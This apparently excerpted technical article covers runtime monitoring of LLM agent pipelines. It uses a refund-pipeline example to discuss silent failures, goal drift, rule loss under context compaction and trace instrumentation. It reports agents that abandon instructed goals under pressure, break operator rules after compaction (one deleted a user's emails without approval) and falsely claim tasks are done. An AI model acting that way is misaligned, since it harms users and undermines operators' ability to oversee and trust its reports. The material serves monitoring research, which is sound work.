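# Runtime Monitoring of LLM Agent Pipelines, and the Risks of Agents That Update Their Own Policies

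## Agent pipelines, their goals and their policies

Runtime monitoring of language-model agents means checking, while a system of agents is running, whether it still meets the goals its operators built it for. Engineers have monitored websites and cloud services for decades, mostly by watching for crashes, errors and slow responses. Agent systems need those checks too, but they can also get the work wrong while answering every request promptly and logging no errors. The problem has become more pressing because some agents now rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools based on earlier runs, which can repair a failing system but can also cause the failure.

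### Agents, pipelines and traces

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in a text and produces a likely continuation. Its weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model's output names an action, such as a database query, then ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task ends. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for systems with several agents, divides an agent into four parts: the inputs (a user's request, a developer's constraints, retrieved documents, saved state), the model, an interface through which it uses tools, and the outputs. Each step builds on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect many later steps.

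An agent pipeline consists of several LLM agents and tools that pass work to one another to complete a task. Most pipelines in commercial use are fairly rigid. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always goes through coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification, and the agent can make choices only within each stage. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and the field has changed since the study.

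Suppose an online shop sends its 200 daily refund requests to a pipeline of four agents. The intake agent reads the customer's message and extracts the order number and the complaint. The record-lookup agent calls a tool that fetches the order from the shop's database. The decision agent applies the shop's refund rules and issues a refund, refuses one, or asks for the item back. The reply agent writes to the customer. The pipeline resolves 180 requests a day (90%) correctly and gets the other 20 wrong for various reasons.

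Each request leaves a trace, which is an ordered record of the run's model calls, messages, tool calls, results and timings. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably and distinguishes them from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent's last message may say that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the refund pipeline, the trace would show the order number going into the lookup tool, the record coming back, the decision and the letter. The outcome is whether the customer got the money, which depends on the payment system, and the trace can be wrong about it.

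### The harness

Since early 2026, engineers have used the word "harness" for the material around an agent's model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. It credits the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to Trivedy, who popularized it in a series for LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents.

Sources define the harness differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as code that wraps around the model. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a worked example for developers, describes it as "the full contract around the model" and includes instructions, tools, routing, output requirements and validation checks. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) looks for necessary and sufficient conditions, arguing that earlier surveys list components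 without settling what makes them a unit. A team that counts only code as part of the harness may review every code change but let wording changes go live without review. For monitoring, it is safer to define the harness broadly, as everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including instructions, memory, skills (stored procedures that the agent loads when a task calls for them), tools, control code and checks.

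The harness determines what information reaches the model, which tools the model may call, where state is stored, when validation runs and when execution may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts these jobs into four editable components. In the refund pipeline, "context and state" would cover how much of the customer's history goes into the decision agent's text. "Agent control" would cover the order of the four agents and the number of retries. The "action interface" is the lookup tool and the code that formats its answer. "Verification and recovery" would be, for example, a check that no letter goes out without an order number.

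### Why a line of text changes the policy

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems learn to act, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions. (The shop's own refund policy is a different thing; "refund rules" will do for that.) An LLM agent has a policy in the technical sense, and its weights and its harness fix that policy jointly. Shah and Kathrotia write this as

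$$\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid x;\, M_\theta,\, h)$$

where $x$ is the task, $M_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $h$ is the harness, and $\tau$ is the trajectory, the course the run takes. The run is a random draw, since the same task can unfold differently on two occasions, but $\theta$ and $h$ both shape the distribution from which it comes.

The reason shows up at the level of a single step. Let $s$ be everything that has happened in the run so far. The harness assembles from it a text, $h_{\text{ctx}}(s)$, and gives that text to the model. The model produces an output $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid h_{\text{ctx}}(s))$, and the harness converts $y$ into an action, $h_{\text{act}}(y)$. If both conversions are deterministic, the probability of taking action $a$ is the sum over all the outputs that lead to it:

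$$\pi_{\theta,h}(a \mid s) = \sum_{y\,:\,h_{\text{act}}(y)=a} p_\theta\big(y \mid h_{\text{ctx}}(s)\big)$$

Training changes $\theta$, whereas editing an instruction changes $h_{\text{ctx}}$ without changing $\theta$. After the edit, the same situation produces a different text, so the model assigns different probabilities to what comes next. Suppose the decision agent's instructions allow refunds up to 30 days after delivery, and someone changes the 30 to 14. A customer who writes on day 20 used to get a refund and will now very likely be refused.

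A more damaging instance occurred in April 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added on 16 April, that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It was one of three faults behind two months of complaints, none of which affected the API, which gives customers access to the models without Claude Code. Willison (2026), in a blog note with the same title, concluded that the harness was to blame, not the models. The 3% figure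 comes from a single evaluation, and Anthropic says the instruction hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the figure is a poor guide to how much quality declined for users.

The effect can be much worse than a drop in coding quality. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted extremist statements on X, and its developer, xAI, blamed an outdated instruction that had accidentally ended up in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the company took Grok offline and removed the instruction. This explanation is xAI's own, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's line-by-line test.

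New weights under an old harness also make a new policy. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept older models running because they had gradually adapted their prompts to one model's behavior, and the prompts broke on its successor. Even so, operators control agents mostly through the harness. Fourteen of the 20 case studies used models without tuning their weights, partly because tuning means costly retraining whenever the vendor releases a new version. People wrote the prompts in 79% of the surveyed systems, some with an LLM's help, and only 9% of systems used software that optimizes prompts automatically.

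An agent can do this editing too. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts, skills, memories and tools as editable parts that shape how an agent carries out tasks while the model's parameters stay fixed. A self-edit is a lasting change to an agent's harness that the agent itself proposes, with the weights unchanged. This excludes a plan that an agent writes for one request and then discards. The definition leaves open who approves the change, and much of the safety question depends on that. If the decision agent reviewed last week's failed refunds and drafted a new line for its own instructions, the draft would be a proposed self-edit, and putting it into service would change the policy for every later customer.

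### Component failure and goal-level degradation

A component failure announces itself. A tool returns an error code, a call times out, a reply arrives in a format that the next program cannot parse. Goal-level degradation is a fall in the share of runs that achieve the intended purpose, whether or not any component reports an error. Let $R_x(\tau)$ be 1 if the run met the goal of task $x$ and 0 if it did not. The quantity of interest is then

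$$G = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\ \tau \sim P(\cdot \mid x;\, M_\theta,\, h)}\big[R_x(\tau)\big]$$

the expected success rate over $\mathcal{D}$, the mix of tasks that reaches the pipeline. Shah and Kathrotia use this expression as the thing an improving harness should maximize; for an operator it is the thing to watch. It can fall because the tasks change, because the tools and data around the agent change, or because the weights or the harness do.

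In the refund pipeline, suppose the lookup tool begins to return prices in cents instead of dollars, so that the record for a $45 lamp contains 4500 instead of 45.00. The call still returns a success code, and 4500 is a valid number. Under the shop's rules, a customer whose item arrived broken gets an immediate refund if the item cost less than $100, and otherwise must send it back first. The decision agent therefore treats a broken lamp as a $4,500 purchase and asks for its return, and the reply agent writes a polite letter to the customer saying so. Most requests do not depend on the price, but 20 customers a day who would have got the right answer now get the wrong one. Correct resolutions drop from 180 to 160 a day, or from 90% to 80%, while the dashboard shows four agents running, 200 letters sent and no errors.

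A component did fail here, since the tool returned the wrong unit, and finding that fault will be part of the repair. But no component reported anything, and the loss is visible only to someone who compares the resolutions with what customers were owed. The reverse is just as common in ordinary software. A call times out, a retry succeeds, and the log contains an error although the customer got the refund. One wrong letter doesn't prove a decline either, because this pipeline got 20 requests a day wrong when it was healthy.

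Conventional tests tend to miss such a fault because of what *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) calls the decomposition mismatch. Classical testing relies on evidence about components and a bounded set of tests of how they interact, but agent systems often fail because of how the planner, memory, tools and users combine. The shop's lookup tool would pass a test that checks for a number, and the decision agent would pass a test whose sample orders are in dollars. Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers on validating agent systems and found the fewest, 14, on whether a system stays valid over time.

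Real cases follow the same pattern. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over about eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 unit tests. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. In one, a logging bug saved an error page in place of market signals, and the model wrote it up as an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the user received as a routine digest. In another, a function looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran in a fallback mode for five days. The unit tests passed because their sample files were in the same wrong places. Larger teams also miss such faults. One of the other faults in Claude Code kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent went on working with less and less memory of why it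 had chosen its actions. Anthropic reports that the change passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and that finding the cause took more than a week.

It is harder to say how common silent failure is. Wu studied one system, which he runs himself, and included only incidents with a silent phase, so his data can't show what share of all failures are silent. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, 75.17% of failures triggered no explicit error, and the largest group consisted of missing or underspecified answers. They used three agent designs, mostly small models, and an LLM to grade correctness. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports 75.8% on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal-app tasks, but it measures something narrower. It counts runs in which the agent claimed to have finished and the database showed otherwise, as a share of the failures of agents that make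 such claims explicitly. The near-agreement is probably a coincidence. Both results make it unwise to treat an error-free log as evidence of success, but neither estimates how often agents fail silently in a working business.

### The working loop

Published accounts of how to repair an agent system share a rough order. OpenAI starts from traces, adds human and model feedback, turns the feedback into tests, ranks possible harness changes and passes them to a coding agent, with a developer approving the result before it goes live as the common starting point. Shah and Kathrotia have four stages: diagnose, propose, validate, deploy. Both start from runs that someone has already chosen to examine. An operator with 200 requests a day must first find out that something has gone wrong, which puts two stages in front:

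1. Measure, run by run, whether the customer got the resolution that the refund rules require.
2. Detect when the share of correct resolutions has fallen further below 90% than chance would explain.
3. Locate the agent and the step where the failures began, in this case the lookup call.
4. Build tests from the failed requests, so that anyone can run them again with a known right answer.
5. Propose an edit to the harness, such as code that converts cents to dollars, whether a person or the agent drafts it.
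6. Accept the edit if it repairs the failures without breaking requests that the pipeline used to resolve, and otherwise reject it.

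## How changed tasks, broken tools and drifting context degrade a pipeline

When correct refunds fall from 180 a day to 160, the operator knows that something has changed but not what. Customers may be asking for different things, a tool may be returning different data, or an agent may have stopped following its instructions halfway through a long session. Some of these causes are easy to see in a trace, but others produce traces that look normal and can be found only by comparing the trace with something outside it.

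### Task shift

Task shift is a change in the mix or the nature of the tasks that reach the pipeline. Suppose requests fall into several kinds, where kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the total and the pipeline gets a fraction $g_k$ of that kind right. The overall success rate is then

$$G = \sum_k w_k\, g_k$$

New kinds of request change the shares $w_k$. If the right answer to an old kind of request changes, $g_k$ falls even though the agents behave as before.

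Suppose the shop starts selling subscriptions, and 40 of the 200 daily requests now concern them. The refund rules barely mention subscriptions, so the pipeline gets only half of these requests right. It still resolves 90% of the other 160 correctly, which brings the total to 144 + 20 = 164 correct resolutions, or 82%. The change is clearly visible in the traces, where the intake agent finds no order number in the usual format, the lookup comes back empty, and the agents exchange more messages than usual before reaching a decision.

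Now suppose the shop extends its refund window from 30 days to 60 for the holidays and tells customers, but nobody updates the decision agent's instructions. Each day 20 requests come from customers between day 31 and day 60. The pipeline used to refuse 18 of them, correctly, and refund two by mistake. Under the new rule the 18 refusals are wrong and the two refunds are right, so the number of correct decisions is again 164. The traces match last month's almost word for word. The pipeline would still score 90% on an old test set, because the answer key uses the 30-day window. Statisticians call this kind of shift concept drift, and the evidence for it is in the new rule or in customers' complaints.

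A pipeline can also change the tasks it receives. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where autonomous systems need human judgment, points out that deployed predictions change the data that arrive later. If the shop refunds broken items under $100 without asking for them back, and customers hear about it, more of them will report breakages.

### Loud and silent tool failures

When a tool fails with an explicit error, such as a timeout, the agent and the operator both have a chance to respond sensibly, but the agent can still make a mistake. If the order lookup times out three times, for example, the decision agent may go ahead using the price the customer gave. The error appears in the trace, but the letter to the customer gives no sign of it.

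A silent failure returns a success code and a usable value. One kind is a changed schema, such as the switch from dollars to cents, where the structure or units of the data change but the call still works. Stale results are another. Suppose the lookup tool reads from a copy of the database that updates overnight. A customer who received a refund in the morning and writes again in the afternoon still appears as unpaid, so the decision agent pays twice. Partial results are even harder to notice. If the tool returns only the ten most recent orders and a frequent customer asks about an older one, the reply agent will say it doesn't exist.

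In each case the trace contains a small clue, but only someone who knows what to compare will notice it. Prices are suddenly a hundred times their usual size, the record's timestamp is older than the last payment, or the number of returned orders is repeatedly exactly ten. Conventional programs often crash on such bad data, whereas a language model usually produces plausible text from it, as when Wu's assistant turned an error page into an industry analysis.

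The damage from a silent fault depends on how many requests use the faulty field and how long the fault lasts. A complete ten-minute outage of the lookup tool would affect one or two of the shop's requests. The cents error produces 20 wrong letters a day, or 420 in three weeks.

### Goal drift under pressure

Even if the tasks and tools stay the same, the text an agent works from changes during a run. Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its instructed goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report* by putting agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation sorted the stocks into two groups so that buying for one goal meant neglecting the other. Researchers could therefore infer an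 agent's goal from its purchases without relying on its own description.

In one setting, the agent received news of successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, all pushing it towards the other goal. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change course. In a second setting, the agent had system prompt instructions to pursue the other goal temporarily, as a means to its real one, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. A third setting combined the two.

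Let $\phi_b$ be the share of its available budget that an agent invests in goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed baseline run, and $\phi_e$ the same share in the test run. Drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. There is a second score for drift through inaction. It compares the shares of the final portfolio, $\psi_e$ and $\psi_b$, that remain in stocks the agent bought for the temporary goal and should have sold:

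$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged them over 20 random seeds.

All four models drifted under pressure when the system prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding an instruction to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case. The most effective messages appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Refund agents regularly read sympathetic appeals, so this result seems more relevant to customer service than the stock-trading task would suggest.

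Switching back from a temporary goal proved harder than resisting pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its goal-switching runs, even when the temporary phase exceeded 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Its only drift was a small amount through inaction in the hardest conditions. Across models, agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones. A monitor that only checks each action for errors would miss this kind of drift, because the error is an action the agent didn't take.

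Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the instructions was enough to cause drift. They replaced the long temporary phase with one message that repeated a single token to the same length, and most drift scores fell well below the originals. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue patterns already in their context. They acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The second test may also partly measure general breakdown, because an agent that copies random strings stops calling tools altogether and receives the maximum drift score.

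The models are several generations old, and the report itself recommends against using its simulation to compare newer ones.

### Drift inherited from another agent's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models, mostly from 2025, through the same simulation. With profit as the goal and a stricter system prompt, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted under the same prompt, so the improvement must come at least partly from the newer models.

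After GPT-4o mini had run the fund for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal, a newer model received the complete history and ran the fund for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although both had resisted direct pressure. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually named the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

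In the most demanding test, each model continued from a history in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and then failed to switch back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks. Menon and colleagues count keeping those stocks as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget.

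Some of what looks like drift may come from misreading the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A model's general obedience to its system prompt also poorly predicted its resistance to drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models that had picked up drift from GPT-4o mini.

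The experiment with 30 quarters of pressure used a single GPT-4o mini history and ten seeds per condition, so the ranking of models could change with different material. The direction of the effect matters more for pipelines, because operators routinely pass one agent's history to another, such as when a cheap model handles the first messages and a stronger one takes over the difficult cases. A test that starts the stronger model with a clean history would miss this failure.

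### Rules lost when a long history is summarized

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history approaches this limit, most harnesses have a model summarize it, then discard the original and continue from the summary. This process is called compaction. Suppose the decision agent handles a day's refunds in one session, and in the morning a manager tells it not to refund any lamps until the supplier has confirmed a defect. At noon the harness compacts the history into a summary that lists completed and pending refunds but omits the hold on lamps. At one o'clock the agent refunds a lamp, and the refund looks normal to anyone who reads the trace only from noon onwards.

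*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this sequence with seven models and nine tasks. Each episode set a rule, such as no emails outside the company, then added a long stretch of ordinary work, and ended with a request that the agent could fulfill only by breaking the rule. No model broke the rule when the whole history was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate varied widely by model, from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Chen also asked three other models to judge whether the rule was still in the summary. By majority vote, it was present in 18 episodes, none of which ended in a violation, and absent in 63, of which 40% ended in a violation.

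The length of the text doesn't explain this. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in a long uncompressed history, broke it in 60% of episodes when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and obeyed again when he put it back. Chen then had three models work from each other's summaries, using five company-specific rules:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
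| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record therefore came largely from the summaries it wrote for itself. But with the same DeepSeek summarizer, the violation rate still ranges from 33% to 93% depending on which model acts as the agent, so Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent is too strong. Smaller differences are weak evidence because each cell has only 15 episodes.

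Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific policies, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for widely shared safety norms, such as keeping a customer's social security number private. Models tend to refuse to violate such norms even without instruction, but their training doesn't cover a particular shop's hold on lamps. Rules lost force when they were in a user instruction, in memory or in a tool's output, but not when they were in the system message, which the harness preserved. Chen deliberately used a tight word limit for the summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% as he raised the limit from 15 words to 300, so the 30% figure is an estimate for aggressive compaction.

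Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based their example on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. Their agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user only prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%). The 37% is close to Chen's 40%, but the tasks are too different to read much into that.

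Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. In the case that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary had also restated the task as deleting promotional email, so a summary can distort the goal as well as omit a rule.

They then measured retention more widely by inserting constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived summarization. However, most of their summarizers were open-weight models, and they built the long histories for two of the three scenarios by joining shorter ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher retention in real coding sessions, where 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given in 44 sessions survived the next summary.

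Summaries omitted only 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on the information needed to continue the task. An agent can recover the plan for a program from its half-finished files, but a request to leave one folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

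That would also explain why compaction did so little harm to their benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well on long research and programming tasks regardless of when compaction began within the tested range. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found much greater losses on tasks that an agent had reliably solved before compaction. When only 10% of the accumulated context was kept, accuracy fell to between 46.0% and 68.5%, depending on which model did the compacting. The harsh limit probably explains part of the gap. The choice of tasks may also contribute, since benchmarks differ in what an agent can recover from its files.

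Operators may not notice that an agent has stopped following a rule if its score stays the same. For example, the share of correctly resolved refunds may stay at 90% while the agent ignores the hold on lamps, unless the definition of a correct resolution includes that hold.

Two of these studies also tested keeping the rules outside the summary as a remedy. Chen's harness copied each rule back word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages as they arrived, and more than 90% survived. Both methods work only if a rule is explicit and the harness or small model identifies it as a rule.

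### How errors pass from agent to agent

The problems described so far mostly arise within one agent's context. In a pipeline, problems can also arise between agents, because each agent has its own role and sees only part of the work. An agent can achieve the subgoal of its role in a way that defeats the pipeline's purpose.

Suppose the intake agent's instructions ask it to pass on complete records. A customer writes about a broken lamp but forgets the order number. The intake agent fills the gap with the number of the customer's most recent order, which was for a kettle. The lookup agent retrieves the kettle's data. The decision agent sees that the kettle arrived 50 days ago and refuses the refund under the 30-day rule, and the reply agent explains the refusal. The intake agent did what its instructions literally asked, and the other three did their jobs correctly on a false premise. The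 trace shows the error, because the order number in the intake agent's output appears nowhere in the customer's message, but someone or something still has to find it among hundreds of traces.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a related danger it calls mixed motives, where agents competently pursue their individual goals but the combined result is harmful. It also notes that interaction can make familiar failures more common, as feedback and propagation amplify them. The temporary goals in Arike and colleagues' simulation resemble subgoals, because the agent received them as a means to an end, and several models kept pursuing them.

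Uncorrected errors add up across a pipeline. If each of the four agents in the refund pipeline is right 97.4% of the time when its input is right, and no agent repairs an earlier mistake, the pipeline is right in $0.974^4 \approx 0.90$ of cases, which is its normal rate. If one agent's accuracy falls to 90%, the pipeline's falls to about 83%. The operator sees the seven-point drop at the end but can't tell which agent caused it. Real pipelines can do better if a later agent checks its input.

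Often no agent checks the evidence passed on from earlier stages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later stages committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Having agents criticize each other's estimates can introduce a different error. In a second case where agents did this, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

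The most widely used classification of such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, it organizes 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to agent teams that adapt the way they collaborate, sets out three broad categories. Applied to the refund pipeline, they might look like this:

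| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Agents violate their task or role, or have no clear condition for stopping | The decision agent writes to the customer itself, and then the reply agent writes again |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents restart conversations, leave the task or ignore each other's input | The lookup agent reports two orders, and the decision agent considers one |
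| Task verification | Agents check intermediate or final results badly or not at all | The letter confirms a refund that the payment system rejected |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a later study of LLM agents that carry out investigations, gives prevalence rates for its own traces, including 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment, 7.4% for task derailment and 9.1% for incorrect verification. These match the percentages that Cemri and colleagues published with the taxonomy, so they appear to be carried over rather than measured again. The study's comparison of successful and failed traces is more useful, and indicates that verification failures strongly predict a failed task.

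Cemri and colleagues also based MAST on systems whose agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator (a program or agent that assigns the work). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that keep their information private and act for different people or organizations. Some of MAST's modes, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise there. Others change their meaning, because an action that serves one party can be a failure for another. If the shop's pipeline negotiated with a courier company's agent over a damaged parcel, withholding information might be a fault or what the shop wanted.

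### Aging agents and the claim that drift is inevitable

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses simulation to estimate how agents decline over long runs. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems, and detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions. Rath modeled 847 workflows, gave them the "behavioral characteristics" of several commercial models and generated the correctness labels synthetically. The paper's abstract and results describe the figures as simulated or projected, but its limitations section wrongly suggests that they came from real deployments, referring to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of 18 months. Because the figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, they are not evidence that every agent eventually declines, or of how fast deployed agents do. The paper's list of things to watch is still useful,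 and includes changes in which tools an agent calls and how often people have to intervene.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reach the opposite conclusion from experiments with actual models. At each turn $t$ of a conversation, they compared the probabilities that a test model assigned to the next tokens, $q_t$, with those of a reference model, $p_t$, for which they used GPT-4.1:

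$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. $D_t$ fluctuated around a stable level in both a rewriting task with increasingly contradictory instructions and simulated conversations about shopping and flights. If drift had accumulated, $D_t$ should have climbed from turn to turn. Reminding the model of its goal generally lowered the level. The study estimated this level by fitting the change from one turn to the next as $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$ plus noise. If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and $D_t$ settles around $-a/b$. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

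The result is evidence against runaway drift, but only over the eight turns of the rewriting task and the ten or so of the conversations. Both used small and medium open-weight models, which in the conversations played the customer, not the agent. A negative $b$ also doesn't require a force that pulls the model back. Values that scatter at random around a fixed average produce one too, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one. An equilibrium can also be bad, as when an agent wrongly refuses every tenth refund day after day.

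Compaction offers a clearer mechanism for aging, because a rule that one summary omits can't reappear in the next unless something restates it. Salle and colleagues followed three rules against cheating through long programming runs. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, though few runs lasted that long. If every rule had the same chance of surviving each summary, fewer than 3% would remain after ten, but about a third did. No single rate fits all the models, because Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Chen saw violations rise from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. In Salle and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4's task scores showed no decline even after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's began to decline after about eight. The missing rules don't explain when agents began to cheat in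 these runs, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

Most of the models that Menon and colleagues tested held their goal through 30 quarters of pressure, and some summarizers kept nearly every rule, so drift is not inevitable over the lengths tested so far. It becomes likely when an agent works from a history that already contains drift or from a summary that omits the instruction. Nobody has yet shown with real traces what happens to an agent over many months of continuous work.

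## Measuring from traces whether the goal was met

A trace records what the agents did, but the operator needs to know whether the customer got the right resolution. The operator therefore has to record enough of each run to judge it, then score it $R_x(\tau) = 1$ if the resolution was right and $0$ if it wasn't. The average of a day's scores estimates $G$, the pipeline's success rate.

### What a trace contains

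Many tracing tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end, a status and a link to the operation that triggered it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, use such spans for model calls, tool calls and whole agent runs, and nest them to show which operation led to which. In the refund pipeline, a customer's afternoon message about a broken lamp might produce this trace:

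```
invoke_workflow refund-request
  invoke_agent intake
    chat
  invoke_agent record-lookup
    chat
    execute_tool get_order       order 5512 -> price 45.00, refunded 0.00
  invoke_agent decision
    chat
    execute_tool issue_refund    order 5512, 45.00 -> accepted
  invoke_agent reply
    chat
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardize the names of these operations and of fields such as the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation and the token count. Recording the instructions and chat history is opt-in, so with default settings an operator may learn that the decision agent ran and used 900 tokens, but not what it read. The version field is useful only if someone updates it. If the shop assigns a new version whenever a prompt's wording changes, it can compare the runs before and after the change.

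Handoffs between agents are harder to reconstruct. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a monitoring layer that records each tool call's name, arguments, output and time, but identifies only the agent that made the call, not the full chain of agents that led to it. In the refund pipeline, this record would show that the lookup agent searched for the kettle order, but not that the intake agent had supplied the wrong number. The OpenTelemetry conventions are also still under development. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, warns that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what an LLM call means.

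### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The easiest way to judge whether an agent met its goal is to read its last message, but that message can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund although the database has no record of one. The study covers 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent falsely claimed completion in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, the figure was 3%. This suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, but telecom was the only setting with such checks, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

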